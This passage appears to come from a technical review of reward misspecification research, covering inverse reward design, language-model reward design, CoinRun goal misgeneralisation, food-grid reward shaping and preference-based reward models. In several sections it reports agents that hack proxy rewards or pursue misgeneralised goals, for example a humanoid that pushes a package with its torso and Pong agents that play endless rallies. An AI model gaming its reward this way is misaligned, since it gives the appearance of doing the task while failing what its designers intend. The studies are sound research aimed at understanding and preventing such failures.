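If Rob picks the route with the highest average reward, it still drives through the lava. Averaging over reward functions is equivalent to planning with a single average reward function, so the uncertainty Rob computed has no effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use *risk-averse planning*. Rob draws a sample of weights from the posterior and chooses the path, here the detour, whose reward is highest under the worst weights in the sample.

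They tested two versions of this rule. In the first, Rob looks for the single set of weights that is worst for the whole path. In the second, Rob looks for the worst weights at each step separately. The second is more cautious and proved considerably more robust. They suspect this is because the sample of weights is limited. With separate steps, it is enough for some set in the sample to give lava a low reward, whereas the first version needs one set that gives every kind of terrain a low reward at once.

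Worst-case planning also depends on the baseline used to score routes. Suppose Rob scores each route by how much better it is than the route through the lava. That route now scores 0 whatever lava is worth, while the detour scores −25 if lava is worth +20. Worst-case planning then sends Rob through the lava, because the detour risks missing out on something good. Of the three baselines that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried, the average feature counts from training worked best. In the example, these contain no lava, so only crossing it counts as a gamble. They attribute the result to the similarity between their training and test maps, and expect the right baseline to vary with the situation.

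### The Lavaland experiments

The experiments took place in Lavaland, a simulated grid on which the robot moves in four directions. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. On both, the designer wanted the robot to reach the target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The written reward also stayed fixed, and only the robot's interpretation of it could adapt.

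In the first condition, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava, and the proxy's weight on lava had never mattered in training. The second condition modelled reward hacking. The robot had two sensors that always agreed about the terrain in training, but on the test maps one sensor classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. If the proxy relied on the wrong sensor, a robot that followed it literally would go into the lava. A robot using inverse reward design can infer that shifting weight between the sensors would have made no difference in training, so it heads for a target that both sensors recognise.

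The other two conditions removed the lava indicator. Each square produced 50 numbers, drawn from a distribution that depended on its terrain. In one condition, the designer fitted a linear reward directly to the numbers, using 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. In the other, a classifier labelled each square as one of those three terrains, and the reward function used the labels.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recorded how often the robot touched lava and compared it with a robot that took the proxy literally. In the first two conditions, the robot that used inverse reward design reliably avoided the lava, and it did about as well with the 50 raw numbers. The raw-number result is the most interesting of the four because nobody had told the robot that lava existed. Many different weightings of the 50 numbers give similar rewards for dirt, grass and targets but different rewards for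 squares that look like none of them, so a robot that plans for the worst case avoids those squares. The classifier condition was much harder for every method because the classifier had to label lava as one of the terrain types it knew, and on most maps there was a fair chance that it would label at least one lava square as a target.

These experiments show that the method produces caution in the right places, but they show less about whether it recovers what designers mean. The experimenters picked the proxies at random in the first two conditions and set the values themselves in the others, so they never tested the method on a reward function written by a designer. The only measure was contact with lava, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score.

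### Gold, and questions about it

Worst-case planning makes a robot avoid good surprises along with bad ones, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge with the example of a giant pot of gold. If the strange square in the table is worth +20, the route across it earns 17 and the detour −8, so Rob earns 25 points less by being cautious. That loss may be acceptable where a mistake would destroy the robot. A cautious delivery robot in a city, where something unfamiliar turns up on every street, would probably deliver few parcels.

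They propose that the robot ask Alice questions, using the posterior to choose which ones. In the example, Rob is fairly sure about grass but has no idea about lava, so one answer from Alice about lava would settle whether the detour is necessary.

She could also answer before Rob leaves the workshop. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) introduces ReQueST, a method in which people judge behaviour that hasn't happened, so the agent can learn about dangerous states without visiting them. In a navigation task, the reward model recognised all of the unsafe states and the agent never entered one. The baseline methods didn't learn about any of them, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The reward models also transferred to environments where the agent started from different positions. That is a milder change than a new kind of terrain, and it isn't obvious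 that a procedure for generating hypothetical situations would produce lava if neither the designers nor the data had supplied any.

### What the sensors leave out

A more basic objection is that the robot can only be uncertain about differences it can detect. The 50 numbers in Lavaland happened to include some that distinguished lava from other terrain. If lava had produced the same readings as dirt, every candidate reward function would have given it the value of dirt, and the robot would have driven in with full confidence. The cleaning robot has the same problem with the potted plant. Inverse reward design would make it wary of the pot if it could distinguish potted soil from crumbs on a floor, because nothing in training required the reward function to treat them differently. But if its only sensor is the scale under its bin, it would register the soil as another 60 grams and have no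 reason to be wary.

Sensors that register the difference may not be enough, because the candidate reward functions must also be able to express what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use linear rewards and warn that the method would probably fail if Rob saw terrain as red, green and blue values. In their pictures, lava is red, grass is green and the target is yellow. With pure colours, yellow is red plus green, so under any linear reward function the target's reward is the sum of the rewards for lava and grass. No weights can make the target good and the other two bad, so the inference would spread its probability over candidates that are all wrong.

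This second difficulty comes from the linear implementation more than from the idea. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires only a prior over possible reward functions and a practical way to approximate the posterior. But the need for a practical approximation is a real constraint, because the original method has to solve planning problems during inference, which its authors call a bottleneck. This is manageable on a small grid, but for a coding agent both the planning and the set of possible reward functions would be far more complex.

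The method also requires the robot to have an accurate record of the environment the designer had in mind. Suppose Alice's training map had contained a pool of lava right where the proxy sent the robot, and she never noticed. Rob would infer that she had seen the result and liked it, and would become confident that lava is harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a designer's errors as random and leave systematic ones for later work, but forgetting that lava exists seems like an error a designer would make more than once.

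Finally, the posterior describes what Alice wanted when she wrote the proxy. It would not help the robot's owner who took a night job, because a wish that came later cannot be inferred from the old reward function.

### From paintbrushes to modelling clay

Rob can do Bayesian inference but lacks common knowledge. Almost anyone could have told it that lava is bad and gold is good, without knowing anything about Alice. In 2017 there was no convenient way to supply such knowledge. Language models now provide one, and *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses them to transfer a learned reward function to objects a robot has never seen.

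Suppose a person shows a robot arm how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. The robot infers a reward function about paintbrushes from the demonstrations, but next week the table holds modelling clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber. GIFT keeps the reward function and changes the description of the scene. A language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, first compares the person's demonstrations with ordinary movements in the same scenes and infers an intent such as "pack art supplies". When new objects appear, the model matches each one to a training object that plays the same role under that intent, or labels it a distractor. Here it matches the clay to the paintbrush and labels the toothbrush a distractor, and the robot applies its old reward function to the translated scene.

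The person's intent determines which objects count as similar. If they had wanted to set aside painting supplies, watercolours would match the paintbrush and clay wouldn't. Matching by appearance tends to pick the scrubber, and matching by name tends to pick the toothbrush.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks: carrying a mug, sweeping paper away from a spill, packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer. The tasks used more than 50 objects, with different ones in training and testing. For each scene, they checked, for 250 pairs of movements, how often the translated reward function picked the one preferred by a simulated person, who was represented by a known reward function. GIFT beat the next best method by 7% on the mug and spill tasks and by 20% on the backpack and drawer tasks, where several intents were plausible. The alternatives included the same language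 model without the inferred intent, so general knowledge alone doesn't account for the gain. On a physical arm, GIFT also favoured packing the clay and storing a phone among the valuables.

GIFT is the only 2026 method discussed here that responds to change after deployment. The objects and their layout can change, while the learned reward function and the inferred intent stay fixed. GIFT deals well with the pot of gold, which a language model can presumably recognise as valuable. But Amin and colleagues note that it doesn't yet measure confidence or abstain when confidence is low, and in Lavaland that could be fatal. Suppose the language model matches lava to grass, as another thing to keep off. The lava square then scores −3 and the route through it scores −6, compared with −8 for the detour, so the robot drives in. Labelling lava a distractor would be worse still.

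Amin and colleagues prove a bound on the error that translation can introduce. The translated scene's reward stays close to the untranslated scene's reward as long as the matched objects are similar enough and the reward function varies smoothly with similarity. But both rewards come from the learned reward function, which the researchers say may give arbitrary values to unfamiliar objects, so the untranslated scene's reward may be far from what the person wants. The smoothness assumption also rules out much of the arbitrariness that made translation necessary.

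GIFT and inverse reward design fail in opposite ways, because GIFT always produces an answer about a new object and inverse reward design never does. A robot could use a language model's guess when confidence in it is high and act cautiously otherwise. Amin and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future work, in which the robot estimates its uncertainty and asks the user questions, much as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did nine years earlier.

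### Rewards written by language models

A designer who had thought of lava from the start would have needed neither method. Two other projects from 2026 use language models to help people write a better reward function before the agent starts work. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, which builds a reward function without running the agent. This matters when trial runs are slow or dangerous.

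EARS begins with a conversation between two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. They agree on a few measurable features, such as the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of a lockdown, and write code to compute each one. The system then makes up possible outcomes by picking values for these features and asks which of two outcomes is better. It might ask whether fewer critical cases under a long, strict lockdown are better than more cases under looser rules. It chooses each pair so that the preferred outcome varies as much as possible across the reward functions still consistent with earlier answers. The answers determine how much weight each feature gets in the reward function.

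Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on the traffic, COVID and insulin tasks that Pan and colleagues had used, with two objectives for each. They scored a reward function by how closely its ranking of 500 simulated runs matched the ranking under the true reward, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They compared EARS with direct prompting, in which a language model writes a reward function when asked. For an insulin objective that puts health risks first, both methods received the same realistic description of what was wanted. Direct prompting scored 0.27 and EARS scored 0.85. A far more detailed description did not help direct prompting, which scored 0.21. The model seems to have been worse at turning a description into the right numerical trade-offs than at comparing concrete outcomes.

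EARS did not always outperform direct prompting. For a traffic objective that balances speed against safe distances, EARS scored close to zero with the realistic description, below the 0.27 from direct prompting. Both did very well when the goal was just high average speed.

A language model expressed the preferences in these comparisons, and a formula did in others. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted that formula to the same 500 runs they later used for scoring, which may have inflated the results. Whether people can give sensible answers about invented outcomes, some of them physically impossible, remains untested. The researchers also didn't train agents on the finished reward functions, because training in these simulators takes a lot of computation. This omission matters because Pan's agents often hacked proxies that still correlated well with the true reward.

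*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes RDA, a system that tests reward functions by training agents on them and checking what the agents do. RDA starts from an instruction, such as walking up to a package, standing behind it and pushing it to a goal. A model that interprets both images and text, here GPT-5, splits the instruction into subtasks and writes several candidate reward functions as code. The system trains a policy on each candidate in a simulator. The model then scores every subtask from videos of the results and rewrites the code. This cycle runs five times.

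In one run, a simulated humanoid reached the goal by leaning on the package with its torso. The model detected the weak hand contact and changed the code so that the reward for forward movement was proportional to the contact of whichever hand was touching the package less. On this task, the humanoid delivered the package successfully within the first two cycles, but its score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over all five. With Eureka, an earlier system whose language model revises rewards from numerical statistics without observing the behaviour, the score was 0.28, and the humanoid tended to throw the package.

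On four humanoid tasks, RDA scored 0.70 for following instructions and Eureka scored 0.47, although Eureka completed the tasks slightly more often. The benchmark's human-written reward functions scored 0.25. On twelve simpler robot-arm tasks, the gap between RDA and Eureka was much smaller, at 0.95 to 0.87. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, assigned all of these scores from videos, so they show agreement between two related models and are only indirect evidence of what a person would think of the behaviour.

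Watching the agent catches some of the failures that Pan and colleagues described, because the model observes the policy that training produced. But RDA revises the reward function only in the simulator, and the function it delivers is as fixed as Alice's. Lee and colleagues could run the process again for a warehouse with a new ramp, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could collect new preferences after a change in policy. In both cases, someone would first have to notice the change and decide that the old reward function no longer covered it.

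## Correct rewards in a changed world: the moved coin and the moved food

An agent that starts to fail after a change doesn't always need a new reward function. In the two experiments in this section, the designers wanted the same thing before and after the change, and the reward function still expressed it. The agents failed because of what they had learned. A game-playing agent had finished learning before the coin moved, so it couldn't correct itself. Agents that looked for food in a small grid kept learning throughout their lives, so what mattered was how quickly they could stop returning to a place that no longer had food.

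### A coin that was always on the right

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the player starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave their agent 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The agent learned from screen pixels over 200 million steps in 100,000 computer-generated levels. The layouts varied, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

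The researchers then stopped training and put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and got over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, "go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward in every level, so the reward favoured neither, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

This was the first experimental demonstration of goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from a failure of capability, where an agent does nothing sensible in new conditions. Their formal test compares how well two explanations fit the agent's path. One is that the agent was heading for some goal, and the other is that it was a "device" reacting to its surroundings by a fixed rule. If the goal explanation fits better and the reward is still low, the agent has misgeneralised. In a small grid,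 the test gave a probability of being goal-directed above 0.999 for a policy that walked straight to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for one that wandered at random until it met a familiar route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

A designer who can still measure the reward after deployment can often tell the two failures apart more simply, by checking the agent's score. A robot that digs up a potted plant scores highly on its flawed reward function, whereas the CoinRun agent scored badly on the reward it was trained on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws the same distinction and uses the coin as its example of misgeneralisation.

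The score has to be compared with a baseline, because many coins lie on the agent's way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a normally trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for the baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. A method that first let the agent collect images from 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward information, raised the figure to 71.70%.

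### What the agent had learned instead

"Go right" describes the agent's behaviour well, but not what its value function learned. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with PPO, in which a *critic* learns the value function and an *actor* learns the policy with the critic's help. The critic gave high values to scenes at the end of a level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. To test whether the actor's policy matched these values, the researchers made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the actor went straight through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases in which it got that far.

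So the agent had two wrong goals. Fixing the value function alone might not have been enough, because, as Langosco and colleagues note, a policy could misgeneralise even if the critic had learned the true values.

Agents in other games also learned substitutes for the intended goal. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent was rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys. It trained where chests were plentiful and keys were scarce, and when the proportions were reversed, it went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for. Keys had acquired learned value as a means to reward, like the hallway that leads to the cleaning robot's kitchen.

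In a third maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the designer meant by "yellow line", which the training mazes left ambiguous. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. The proof does not establish how often this happens.

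Inverse reward design handles the same ambiguity by continuing to consider many possible reward functions. An ordinary agent learns one policy, and its behaviour during training does not reveal which of the possible goals that policy serves.

### How much variety repairs the behaviour

The obvious fix is to move the coin during training as well. Langosco and colleagues found that placing it at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and that more randomisation helped further. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The agent's behaviour in the corner maze was harder to correct. It improved as the researchers enlarged the region around the corner where the cheese could appear, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the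 region was quite large.

These figures don't transfer from one game to another. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of *distinguishing levels*, those where pursuing the wrong goal reduces reward, from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, a mouse looking for cheese in a corner needed a share of about 10% to learn the right goal, as did the agent in a version of the keys and chests game. A share of 1% was enough when the cheese usually lay on a dish and the wrong goal was to reach the dish.

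They also explain why a few such levels can fail to help. Suppose the cheese has moved in one maze out of a hundred, and the mouse gets 1 point for finding it and 0 otherwise. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages 0.99, while a mouse that looks for the cheese averages 1. Real training never finds exactly the best policy, so if it tends to end within 0.02 of the best average, it may well produce the mouse that runs to the corner. Their first theorem shows more generally that if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training, some policy that fully pursues the wrong goal counts as good enough.

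Their remedy is to have a second program, the adversary, pick levels instead of drawing them at random. It picks the levels where the agent's regret, the gap between its return and the best possible return, is greatest. The corner-running mouse has a regret of 0 in ordinary mazes and 1 in mazes where the cheese has moved, so the adversary picks mazes with moved cheese, however rare they are, and the mouse's average return drops sharply. The second theorem is that a policy within a small margin of the best possible worst-case regret is also within that margin of optimal for any mixture of levels it might meet later.

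In practice, the adversary has to find those levels and estimate the regret. All the regret-based methods tested worked in the corner maze when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most flexible method, which edits and replays levels, worked in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, provided it could compute the best possible return exactly. In the keys and chests game, it did worse than ordinary training when it used a realistic estimate based on the highest return the agent had achieved in a level. The agent rarely did well by chance in levels with few chests, so the adversary underestimated how much better the agent could have done. When training contained no distinguishing levels, the method worked only if its edits could create some.

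The reward must also be right in the unusual levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be. In the flat with the potted plant, cleaning has high regret and digging has none, so an adversary would fill the training with potted plants until the robot learned to dig. The remedy for a wrongly learned goal could thus worsen the effects of a wrong reward function.

### Old goals that survive retraining

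A designer who discovers the failure late might retrain the agent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what remains of the first goal after retraining. Their agents learned to navigate small mazes to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Most were then trained to reach a different object. The researchers tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, some with colours and shapes that no agent had trained on, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

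A single score per object, fitted separately for each agent, predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often. These predictions were correct for 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting. After the second stage, the agents still favoured features of their first goal. The second reward function was correct for its task, but the mazes in that stage contained only the new goal, so an agent lost no reward by also favouring the old one.

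The problem was worse when the goals shared a feature. An agent trained on a red cross and then on a red ring developed a stronger preference for red, and it valued the ring shape much less than it would have if the first goal hadn't been red. An agent that can already find the reward using one feature has little pressure to learn another. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences significantly.

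Brown and Young could predict much of this from the training history, using a simple model that tracks a few numbers for each agent. Broader rules of thumb look less reliable, because Brown and Young's agents tended to generalise by shape more than colour, whereas Langosco's maze agent went by colour and preferred the yellow gem to the line.

### Food that moves every 1,250 steps

An agent that keeps learning can in principle correct itself, but this may take a very long time. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, placed agents in a 7-by-7 grid with walls and a few harmful squares. An agent gets 1 point for every step it spends on the food square, with no limit on how long it can stay. The food moves to another corner every 1,250 steps, so it moves three times in a life of 5,000 steps.

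The designer wants the agent to collect as much food as possible. Dubey and colleagues asked whether it would collect more if it learned from a different number. They took their inspiration from two human habits, getting used to good fortune and comparing it with something better. Their reward function is

f = w₁·r + w₂·(r − Q) + w₃·(r − ρ)

Here r is the food reward and Q is the agent's current estimate for the action it has just taken, so the second term is positive when r exceeds Q. The third term compares the reward with the *aspiration level* ρ, a fixed standard that the designer supplies. The weights lie between 0 and 1. Following the optimal reward framework, the researchers searched for the settings that led agents to collect the most food.

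| What the agent learned from | Mean food total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 840 | 578 |
| Expectation only | 1,483 | 767 |
| Comparison only | 2,669 | 540 |
| Expectation and comparison | 2,846 | 588 |

The agent with the plain task reward scored lowest on the measure it was trained to increase. Its total was less than the 1,250 points available before the first move, and Dubey and colleagues report that it failed to find the new location afterwards.

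### Why an empty square keeps its value

If the agent is standing on the food and keeps choosing to stay, the value of staying settles at the point where another step no longer changes it. With a discount factor of 0.99, this value is 100 for the task reward, because 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. With only the comparison term and an aspiration level of 0.95, each step on the food is worth just 0.05, and the value settles at 5. With the comparison and expectation terms both at full weight, the expectation term also subtracts the agent's own estimate, and the value settles at 1.04.

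Then the food disappears. The next table shows how the estimate changes with each further step on the empty square while staying remains the preferred action. The step size is 0.1.

| What the agent learns from | Value before the move | Each further step | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 100 | Q ← 0.999Q | 693 to halve |
| Comparison | 5 | Q ← 0.999Q − 0.095 | 52 to reach zero |
| Expectation and comparison | 1.04 | Q ← 0.899Q − 0.095 | 7 to reach zero |

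With the same step size, the cleaning robot's estimate fell by a tenth on every fruitless trip to the kitchen, while the task-reward agent's falls by a thousandth on each step on the empty square. The robot's trips were complete episodes, but each of the agent's steps leads to another, which the agent still values at nearly 100. The agent expected 100, got nothing, and calculates that it can still expect 99, so its error is only 1.

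The agent stays where it is even after its estimate for staying has halved. Estimates start at zero, and one that shrinks by a thousandth at a time never reaches zero, so staying always looks better than an action the agent has never tried. On one step in ten the agent chooses at random, which may move it to a neighbouring square. But the neighbouring squares also have high values, because they used to lead to food, so the agent walks back. To reach another corner, it would need a long run of random moves in the right direction.

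With comparison, every step without food counts as −0.95, which soon makes staying look worse than leaving. The expectation term adds another penalty, because the agent expected 1.04 and got nothing. Dubey and colleagues showed the same pattern in a row of four squares where the food moved from one end to the other after 50 steps. Fifty steps after the move, the task-reward agent still hadn't found the food, while the other two agents had.

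The tables explain the order of the results better than their size, because the search selected different settings for the grid. It selected an aspiration level of 0.9 for the comparison agent, and at that level the estimate takes 106 steps to reach zero.

### A new reward or a different learner

These agents did better because of how their rewards compared with their starting estimates, not because their reward function favored a better policy. Over one unbroken life, subtracting a fixed aspiration level from every reward lowers every true value by the same amount, ρ/(1 − γ), so the best policy stays the same. In the example that amount is 95, which accounts for the drop from 100 to 5 and brings the true values closer to the zeros the agent starts from. An agent with the plain task reward whose estimates all started at 95 would make exactly the same choices as the comparison agent. It would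 treat every untried action as nearly as good as food and would keep trying new ones until it found food.

This trick, called optimistic initialisation, is an old way to encourage exploration. Dubey and colleagues tested it and concluded that comparison can't be reduced to it. But the two are exactly equivalent for a fixed aspiration level and this learning rule, so their result presumably depends on which starting values they tried.

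Subtracting the expectation term, w₂Q, from the reward has the same effect as multiplying the step size by 1 + w₂ and dividing the discount factor by the same amount. At full weight (w₂ = 1), the step size doubles to 0.2 and the discount factor falls from 0.99 to 0.495, so the agent learns faster and looks less far ahead. In the grid, the weight found by the search was 0.1, which gives a discount factor of 0.9. Looking less far ahead does no harm where all the food is in one place, but an agent choosing between a little food nearby and more food further away might settle for the nearby food.

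Dubey and colleagues searched over step sizes and exploration rates for every agent, but they kept the discount factor at 0.99 and the starting estimates at zero. They therefore never tested the plain task reward with the settings that would have made it equivalent to the other rewards, and 840 is probably well below what an agent can achieve with it. The experiment shows that a particular learner can learn poorly from a correct reward function, but not that the reward function had to change.

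### Food aversion and the choice of aspiration

Comparison has drawbacks where food is hard to reach. In a 13-by-13 grid, the food stayed in one place, but the agent jumped to a random square each time it reached the food. Comparison agents visited the food about 103 times on average, and agents that also had the expectation term visited it about 130 times. In a simpler version, where the agent always returned to its starting square, some comparison agents developed what Dubey and colleagues call an aversion to food. From the square next to the food, the learned policy took three steps to reach it instead of one.

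The aversion develops because the agent keeps returning to the foodless starting square, and each visit makes the square's value a little more negative. The more often the agent eats, the more often it lands there, until reaching the food seems like a step towards something bad. The expectation term limits this, because an agent that expects a negative reward and gets zero counts the difference as a gain. In the row of four squares, a comparison agent whose aspiration level was too high learned the right policy, lost it, and recovered it by step 100. The reward is again sound, since the subtraction leaves the best policy unchanged, but the learned values are wrong.

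The aspiration level has to suit the environment. The best level was 0.9 in the grid with moving food, 0.05 in a small grid where the agent jumped after eating, and 0.001 in the large one. A designer who doesn't know the environment in advance has little basis for choosing a level. A suitable level can also become unsuitable over time. When Dubey and colleagues had agents choose among ten options whose payoffs drifted constantly, a fixed aspiration level did slightly worse than the plain task reward (30,880 points against 32,220), and one that rose at every step did better than both (34,609). The best schedule in the large grid instead lowered the level by a tenth halfway through the agent's life.

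All these levels came from a search. In the grid experiments, the search scored candidates on the same 100 environments used to compute the reported means. The best of many candidates is usually partly lucky, so the totals are probably somewhat too high. This matters little for the gap between 840 and 2,669, but more for the 177-point gap between comparison alone and comparison with expectation, especially since the search had an additional weight to adjust when expectation was included.

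### An agent that infers its own pain

Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, added a fourth term, which they describe as a form of self-awareness, to this reward function. The agent observes whether the value of f, which they call its happiness, is negative. It uses the sequence of these observations to estimate the probability that it is in a hidden state called "pain", and subtracts that probability, times a weight, from its reward. A "normal" version recovers quickly and reads the observations well, while a "chronic" one tends to remain in pain and reads them badly.

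When the moving-food experiment was repeated in 300 similar grids, the best agent collected 1,587 points with only the task reward, 3,102 with normal pain added, and 4,143 with chronic pain added.

These gains are large, but introspection can hardly explain them. In the chronic model, a bad observation has a probability of 0.6 whether or not the agent is in pain, so the agent learns nothing from its observations and its estimate stays at about 0.78 for life. With the weights the search found, this amounts to subtracting 0.7 from a reward that is 0.7 on the food and 0 elsewhere. That is equivalent to an aspiration level of 1, and Petrowski and Gašić note the resemblance. Introspection doesn't explain the normal model's gains either, because the task reward in these grids is never negative, so the agent only makes harmless observations and its estimate settles at about 0.05.

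Adding the expectation term allows happiness to fall below zero, so the normal model has something to infer. Agents with expectation and normal pain collected 3,896 points, compared with 2,371 without pain. Agents with the chronic model's constant deduction did better still, with 4,198. The chronic model was also riskier, producing both the best and the worst scores among all the settings tried for agents with task reward and expectation.

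The best chronic agent's total "well-being", as the researchers call it, was negative throughout its life and rose to about zero only when the agent was on the food. They compare this to relief-seeking in addiction. Dubey and colleagues likewise found that the agents that collected the most food tended to be moderately unhappy. But where the deduction is constant, an agent in these grids with higher starting estimates and no deduction would behave identically without ever receiving a negative reward. The sign of the number is therefore weak evidence of what the agent needs in order to do well.

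### Leaving the reward alone and exploring more

If the added terms work mainly by making the agent explore, a designer could leave the reward function as it is and improve exploration directly. *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues, 2022) takes nearly this approach. Its agent learns to predict its observations and rewards, and receives a bonus where the predictions fail, which draws it to the parts of the world that have changed. The bonus does alter the reward the agent learns from, which is a weighted mixture of the bonus and the task reward. But the bonus should shrink as the agent learns to predict the new conditions, whereas an aspiration level stays until somebody changes it.

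They first tested two standard algorithms without the bonus: PPO and DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network. When rewards shifted gradually, PPO recovered but DQN failed completely. DQN explores unsystematically and learns from stored experience, much of which predates the change. It performed much better when it was given the timing of the changes, but designers rarely have that information. PPO also failed when the researchers altered what the agent observed, and adding the bonus made it considerably more robust.

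An exploration bonus that doesn't fade brings back the problem of a wrong reward. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that these bonuses change the reward function and, if they persist, can lead the agent away from the best policy.

Other methods do not change the reward. *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (2026) presents a Q-learning agent that monitors its own performance. When a statistical test detects a significant change, the agent explores more, and it takes larger learning steps when its errors are large. Ordinary Q-learning, whose exploration had already declined, kept its obsolete policy. In *Endogenous Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Curiosity* (2026), the rewarded room changes every 200 steps, and an agent that explores more when its expectations fail consistently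 returned to 80% of its peak reward rate faster than ordinary Q-learning did. The comparison favours that agent a little, since the ordinary agent's random steps fell from 30% towards 1% on a fixed schedule, which suits a world that stops changing.

All of these methods need a sign that something has changed, and the usual signs can be missing. *Tracking Drift* (2026) notes that a change in rewards can alter the best policy without producing any unfamiliar states, so an agent that looks for novelty may miss it. For instance, every square of the food grid is still familiar after the food has moved. An agent that monitors its reward will notice the missing food, but like the cleaning robot that never visits the bedroom, it won't notice an improvement somewhere it never goes unless it keeps exploring even when it has detected no change.

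Choosing how to explore is a separate problem. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) judge exploration by how well an agent's experience can substitute for the experience it would have had under other policies. They constructed one simple environment in which an agent that earned the largest possible bonus of any of four common kinds still learned less than it could have about what it would have found by acting differently. The four kinds reward rarely visited states, prediction errors, control over the future, and information gained.

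## Reward models trained on human comparisons

The designers of CoinRun and the food grid could specify the goal as reaching a coin or a square with food on it. Nobody has a similar rule for a good backflip or a helpful answer, though most people recognise one when they see it. Developers therefore train a reward model to predict which behaviour people would prefer, and the agent learns from the model's predictions. The reward model is trained on behaviour that some version of the agent has already produced. As the agent improves, it starts to behave in ways the data don't cover, so its own learning can put the reward model out of date even if nothing else changes.

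### Learning a reward from pairs of clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, successfully used neural networks to learn rewards from human comparisons in Atari games and simulated robot tasks. Their system runs three processes at once. The agent acts and updates its policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to earn more predicted reward. The system picks pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour, and a person marks which is better, calls a tie or declines to compare them. The system also updates the reward model to fit all the comparisons so far, and the agent continues learning with the updated reward.

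The reward model gives a number for each moment of a clip, and R(A) is the sum of these numbers over clip A. The predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

If R(A) is 2 and R(B) is 1, the chance is 0.73. If the person picks B anyway, training lowers R(A) and raises R(B). Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. Adding the same amount to both sums changes nothing, so the comparisons can't determine where zero lies, and Christiano and colleagues simply set the average reward to zero. (In the food grid, the position of zero had a large effect on how much an agent explored.)

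People sometimes press the wrong button, even when the right answer is obvious. The researchers therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. This keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95, so one careless answer can't force a huge change in the rewards.

With 700 human comparisons per task, agents on eight simulated robot tasks nearly matched agents that learned from the true reward. Atari games were harder. After 5,500 comparisons, agents did well on some games but never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36, already more than the computing for an Atari run, which cost about $25.

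### Endless rallies in Pong

Christiano and colleagues tested whether people need to keep answering throughout training by gathering all the comparisons at the start. A program answered in place of people and always preferred the clip with more true reward, so human error could not affect the results. The agents still did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

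After the human comparisons stopped, the policy kept changing while the game, the designer's objective and the reward model stayed the same. An untrained Pong player presumably misses the ball far more often than it scores, so early clips contain more information about losing points than about winning them. The reward model captured that part of the game, and the agent learned it well. Unlike the CoinRun agent, which learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, the Pong agent was trained on an incorrect reward, so more training on it would not have helped.

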